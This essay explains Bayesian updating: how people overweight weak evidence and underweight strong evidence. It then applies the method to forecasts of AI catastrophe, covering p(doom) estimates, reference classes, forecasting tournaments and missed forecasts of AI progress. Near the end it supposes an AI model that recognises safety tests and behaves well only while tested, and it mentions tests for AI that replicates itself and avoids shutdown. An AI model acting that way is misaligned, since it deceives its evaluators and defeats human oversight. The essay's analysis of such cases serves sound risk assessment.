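Augenblick and colleagues think that people can usually tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they pull their estimate of its strength towards a moderate value. Consistent with this, the pattern was stronger among people whose answers were more erratic and among those who did worse on a short reasoning test, and it weakened with practice.

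This result also explains an old disagreement. The economist Daniel Benjamin surveyed decades of similar experiments in 2019 and concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias." But Augenblick and colleagues point out that none of the experiments he covered with a single clue of this kind had a diagnosticity below 0.6, so researchers had hardly looked at the range where people overinfer.

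The same pattern appeared in a follow-up with another 500 people, which varied the base rate by adding decks so that the green deck had a probability of one-half, one-third or one-quarter. Participants gave the base rate 98% of the weight that Bayes's rule requires, and they neglected it significantly only when the evidence was strong. They did far better than people do with Tom W. The most likely reason is that the screen showed the base rate as a number of decks, and no stereotype competed with it.

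Card decks are artificial, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each of a series of scored or missed shots. A basket late in a close game is much stronger evidence than one near the start. Compared with a calculator built on past games, the fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it.

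Nobody knows the correct probability in real markets, so the researchers compared how much prices moved with how much uncertainty they removed. They measured movement as the squared change in the probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). For anyone who follows Bayes's rule, movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty on average. A price that goes from 50% to 60% and back has a total movement of 0.02 but no reduction in uncertainty, which starts and ends at 0.25. This can happen occasionally to a perfect forecaster, but not regularly.

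Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news was weak, both in betting on about 260,000 sporting events and in roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Close to the outcome, they moved too little or about the right amount. This evidence is less direct than the experiments, because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and the time remaining is only a stand-in for the strength of the news. But it agrees with them, and it comes from people with money at stake.

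### What this means for a forecaster

Overreacting to one weak clue does little harm. Starting from 3%, a clue with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should raise the probability to 3.3%, and someone who treats the ratio as 1.16 reaches 3.5%. The errors compound when people react to many weak clues one at a time, as they do when they follow the news. Twenty independent clues with a ratio of 1.1, all pointing the same way, should raise 3% to 17%, but treating each ratio as 1.16 raises it to 37%.

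Underweighting strong evidence can produce a large error. A likelihood ratio of 20 should raise a probability of 3% to 38%, but a person who acts on the 7.6 in the table stops at 19%. Caution is therefore the right correction only when the evidence is weak. When it is strong, most people need to revise their estimate by more than feels natural.

Strong evidence often comes in small pieces, which makes it easier to underrate. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are one colour and one-third another. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. The second person has better evidence that the urn is mostly red. Each red ball doubles the odds and each white one halves them, so only the surplus of red balls counts. The surplus is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, which gives odds of 8 to 1 and 16 to 1. Most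 people think the first person has better evidence, because 80% of the draws were red rather than 60%. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react less to several clues than to a single clue of the same total strength. So people looking at the same evidence can give too much weight to clues that repeat one another and too little to a large number of clues that don't.

### When the pattern breaks

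At a ratio of 4, people in the card experiment moved too little, yet readers of Tom W's description move much too far. One difference between the two tasks is the number of possible answers. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, ran a similar experiment with coloured balls and varied the number of bags a ball might have come from. With two equally likely bags, people generally underreacted. With three, most participants overreacted, and the share who did so rose steadily up to eleven bags. Ba and colleagues think people cannot attend to every possibility at once, so they concentrate on the one that best matches the evidence. This is close to what Kahneman and Tversky meant by representativeness.

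They also found that when the base rates were unequal, people overreacted to surprising evidence and underreacted to evidence they expected. Tom W's case has both features, since there were nine fields to choose from and the sketch pointed to a small one. But the comparison is not exact, because the bags ran in order from mostly one colour to mostly the other, and fields of study have no such order. Ba and colleagues expect underreaction in some cases where the possibilities are unordered.

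People also sometimes give surprising evidence too little weight. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) found that participants acted as if they had missed 28% of the evidence and misread 19% of the evidence that contradicted their existing view.

*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) offers a model that could account for some of these differences. In this model, the strength of evidence depends on several features of the situation, and people start from what experience has taught them to expect, then adjust only for the features they notice. Someone who overlooks one feature will overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as in the card experiment. Someone who overlooks several may overreact to both, because neglecting one feature can make her too sensitive to another. Bastianello and Imas's own experiments support the model.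 It doesn't give a forecaster a simple way to tell which error she is about to make, but underreaction is most likely when a question has two possible answers and the evidence is plainly stated. She has more reason to suspect overreaction when there are many possible answers and a vivid favourite.

### Adjusting too little from the base rate

The recipe has a further problem when the evidence is strong. Kahneman himself found that people adjust too little from an anchor, so those who start from the base rate may stay too close to it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people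 for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A base rate is a much better starting value than a random number, but starting from one does not ensure that people adjust correctly. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a 2006 paper in *Psychological Science*, reports that people also adjust too little from starting values they came up with themselves, a situation closer to a forecaster's. They move until they reach an answer that seems plausible, so they tend to stop at the near edge of the plausible range.

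When the evidence is weak, the forecaster overrates it but adjusts too little from the base rate. These two errors push her estimate in opposite directions, so it may end up roughly right. When the evidence is strong, she underrates it and again adjusts too little, so both errors leave her estimate too close to the base rate. Nobody seems to have measured the combined effect in people following Kahneman's recipe.

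A forecaster can avoid this by multiplying instead of adjusting by feel. If she starts with odds of 3 to 97 and multiplies by a likelihood ratio of 20, she gets 60 to 97, without being anchored to the starting figure. The arithmetic is easy to delegate to a language model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that leading models with reasoning switched on gave correct probabilities when they had to weigh at most one feature of a case, but made errors with three features and larger ones with five. However, the prompts included the records needed to work out each probability. For real questions, a forecaster usually has to estimate the likelihoods herself, and multiplying won't correct a ratio she has already set too close to 1.

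She can guard against that by asking how often she would see the evidence if the hypothesis were false, and by taking a very small answer seriously. Suppose she finds Tom W's name on the computer science department's list of current students, and such lists wrongly include one outsider in 10,000. The ratio is about 10,000, and the probability rises from 3% to 99.7%. If she had started from 1%, it would still have risen to 99%.

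## Using the recipe to estimate risk from AI

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, often called p(doom), range from almost nothing to near certainty. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls any such number a wild guess but thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Kahneman's two steps help show where this disagreement comes from.

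### Which event, and by when

"Doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, and many estimates come without a date. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom) in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records no definition of "badly" and no deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute has since cited the figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is more specific than his answer.

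In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

The best-defined forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench. In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on a follow-up project, gives the tournament's medians. In May and June 2026 the institute put a similar question to a panel of AI experts. In September it launched AIRO, a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading language models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic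 Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the models' forecasts with the panel's. In all three sets of forecasts, a catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of about a tenth of humanity or more.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% |
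| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Catastrophe | 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.47% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Catastrophe | 2050 | 6% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | 2036 | Above 10% |

Different definitions do not explain the gap between Hubinger and the panel. Extinction by 2036 would also count as a catastrophe by 2050, so to be consistent he must put the panel's event above 10% too, at least five times the panel's figure. The language models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

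### Candidate reference classes

AI has never killed a tenth of humanity, so a forecaster has to take the base rate from other kinds of events that resemble an AI catastrophe in some way.

One candidate for the base rate is humanity's record of survival. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 3,002 chance of extinction in the next century, about 0.03%. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project reasoned in a similar way, starting from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. But none of those centuries contained machines more capable than people. There is also a selection effect, because however great the danger was, anyone alive to check the record will find that humanity survived.

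Earlier dangerous technologies are a closer comparison, and sceptics point out that people have kept control of them. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* added that highly deadly technology has never been cheap and easy to copy. This record is reassuring unless AI is the first exception or helps people develop another technology that is.

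Some sceptics count failed predictions of doom instead. One of them cited Y2K, the fear that computers would break down at the start of 2000. Few predictions in this class have come true, but the sample is biased because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction to it. Some predictions also fail because people act on them. For example, programmers spent years fixing the Y2K fault.

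The concerned forecasters started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, which gives a much higher base rate. However, many species survived, and people design AI, while mammoths had no influence on how humans developed. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often such extinctions happened.

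The estimate depends heavily on the choice among these classes. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) combined and interpreted them in different ways, and got priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction caused by artificial general intelligence by 2070. Most of the classes did not support a probability of doom above 50%. They gave a higher probability, between 5% and 60%, that such systems would come to control the resources humans control now.

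### Why the starting point dominates

Suppose three people agree that the evidence for an AI catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 10. The first starts from a prior of 0.01%, the second from 1% and the third from 10%. After weighing the evidence, they end up at about 0.1%, 9% and 53%. The first still thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, while the third thinks it more likely than not. The first person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,100 to reach even 10%.

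Freitas-Groff's lowest and highest priors differ by a factor of about 2,000 in odds. Evidence that both sides interpret the same way doesn't change that factor. Such evidence can still bring their probabilities close together if it is strong enough, as the student list did for Tom W. For AI, the two sides have no evidence that is both that strong and accepted by both.

### Sceptics and worriers compare notes

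Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The researchers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent forecasters or experts in general.

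For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held moderated calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of even that movement came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk.

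Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the larger tournament also did not materially move either side. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody would soon prove a long-range forecast wrong.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their disagreement. Both groups also expected powerful AI, and put the chance that it would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed more about what would follow, and when. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their probabilities of some very bad outcome from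 AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would narrow the disagreement. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would reduce the disagreement by only about 5%, on average.

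The forecasts of one typical pair show why. Yael, a concerned participant, started at 22.9% and would go to 30.5% if METR found these abilities. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.20% and would go to 0.22%. These changes imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for Yael and about 1.1 for Blake. They did read the evidence differently, but their starting odds differed far more, by a factor of about 150.

The disagreement cannot be put down to base rates alone. Yael and Blake had both weighed arguments about AI before the project began, so their starting figures already included some evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. The median sceptic would have gone from about 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, a likelihood ratio of about 10, but put the chance of such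 a finding at only 1%. We cannot tell from the project how much of the original gap came from reference classes and how much from earlier judgments of the arguments.

### Questioning the evidence

An expert's warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the expert would have been less likely to give it if AI were safe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read Hubinger's warning as a blunder or as fear marketing before Anthropic's planned share sale. Marketing cannot be the whole explanation, because similar warnings go back years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%.

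A better reason for caution is that people who fear AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers. Suppose 80% of them would give such a warning if a catastrophe were coming and 40% would if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a warning raises a prior of 1% to about 2%. Further warnings add less if they rest on the same arguments. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, now sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. Christiano had long worried about AI, so his new urgency is more informative than his agreement with Hubinger.

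A sceptic changing their mind would be stronger evidence, but people disagree about whose change of mind counts. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, the most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become concerned. The concerned group cared more about whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates, but that would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate.

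The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe within ten years and thinks it is equally likely to happen in any of those years. If the catastrophe is coming, there is still a 90% chance that it won't happen in the first year, so a first year without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and lowers her estimate to about 9.1%. If she expects danger only once AI is far more capable, the ratio is close to 1 and her estimate hardly changes.

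People disagree about whether a smaller AI disaster should raise or lower estimates of existential risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what they would think if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group treated this as one of the most alarming possibilities. After an hour, their median forecast of an existential catastrophe in that case was 17%, lower than their starting forecast, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. One reason to lower the estimate is that a smaller disaster might lead governments to act in time.

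Safety tests have a different weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. To use invented figures, suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time. A dangerous model also passes 95% of the time if it recognises the test, but only 20% of the time if it doesn't. Starting from a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, a pass lowers the estimate to about 2% if the model cannot recognise the test. If a dangerous model has an 80% chance of recognising it, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9%.

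A failed test keeps more of its value as evidence than a passed one. If a dangerous model again has an 80% chance of recognizing the test, and still fails at the ordinary 5% rate when it does, it fails 16% + 4% = 20% of the time. A safe model fails 5% of the time, so the ratio is 4 and the estimate rises from 10% to about 31%. A forecaster should therefore ask how likely the model was to notice the test before taking comfort from a clean result.

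### Objections to putting a number on it

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject such estimates as "pseudo-quantification". They argue that an AI catastrophe would be unlike any earlier event, so forecasters have no past cases to count, as an insurer does with accidents. Forecasters also have no reliable model of how a catastrophe would happen, whereas an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid. In their view, this leaves only personal judgment, and a precise percentage makes that judgment look better founded than it is.

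This is a strong objection to treating any of these numbers as a measurement, but it is not an argument for a low number. One concerned participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' project replied that when reference classes conflict, people should distrust extremely confident starting points, and that applies to 0.01% as much as to 90%. Governments also have to decide how much effort to put into addressing the risk, and putting in none makes sense only if the risk is small or nothing can be done about it.

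In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) objects that nobody can usefully score a forecast of human extinction by setting a deadline and waiting. He grants that AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses can be checked and that we may learn something from them about larger ones. He also doubts that an accurate number would help much, citing a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether mainframes or laptops would supply it.

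In his 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people use the term "outside view" for everything from counting similar cases to trusting experts or dismissing ideas that sound strange. The evidence from forecasting tournaments supports counting similar cases much better than the other habits. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the method, which would force someone who says "the outside view is against it" to list the cases.

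*Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, describes a way to set a prior for something that has never happened. The report is about when human-level AI will arrive, but the method can also be applied to catastrophe. The forecaster chooses a probability for the first year by comparison with other rare developments, then lowers it as years pass without the event. If the first-year chance is 1 in 1,000, it falls to 1 in 1,070 after 70 such years. Laplace's rule, which in effect starts from 1 in 2, gives 1 in 72 after the same period. A short record barely changes a low starting probability, so most of the answer still depends on the forecaster's choice of comparison, which the method makes explicit.

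### What superforecasters got wrong about AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be scored within a few years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

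Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he still expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, and they passed that by July.

The largest miss concerned the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year, according to *The AI Forecasting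 Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September, although formal validation could take several years.

A single event that a forecaster gave a 5% chance is weak evidence against them, because such events do sometimes happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. But the same acceleration in AI progress explains many of these misses, so they are not independent. Todd also chose which forecasts to score.

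He explains his mistakes by saying that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older, slower trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. The older trend had more data behind it, but the recent one was the better guide. Forecasters who anchor on past frequencies will be late whenever the process behind those frequencies speeds up. That is a reason, in the first step of the recipe, to check whether the reference class still applies and to change it quickly when it doesn't.

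Forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk of catastrophe, because a technology's consequences can lag well behind its abilities. Most forecasters, including Todd, were wrong about what AI would be able to do by now, but they correctly expected it to have little effect on economic output and employment.

Faster progress should still raise the estimate of risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's forecasts for two scenarios. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. An expert who accepted the panel's overall estimate of 2% and then became certain of rapid progress would move to about 5%. That is still well below Hubinger's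 figure, even though Hubinger's is for a worse event and an earlier date.

The sceptics and concerned forecasters had considered a similar possibility in 2023, when Rosenberg and colleagues asked how their views would change if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned forecaster, learning whether this had happened was expected to widen their disagreement by less than 2%.
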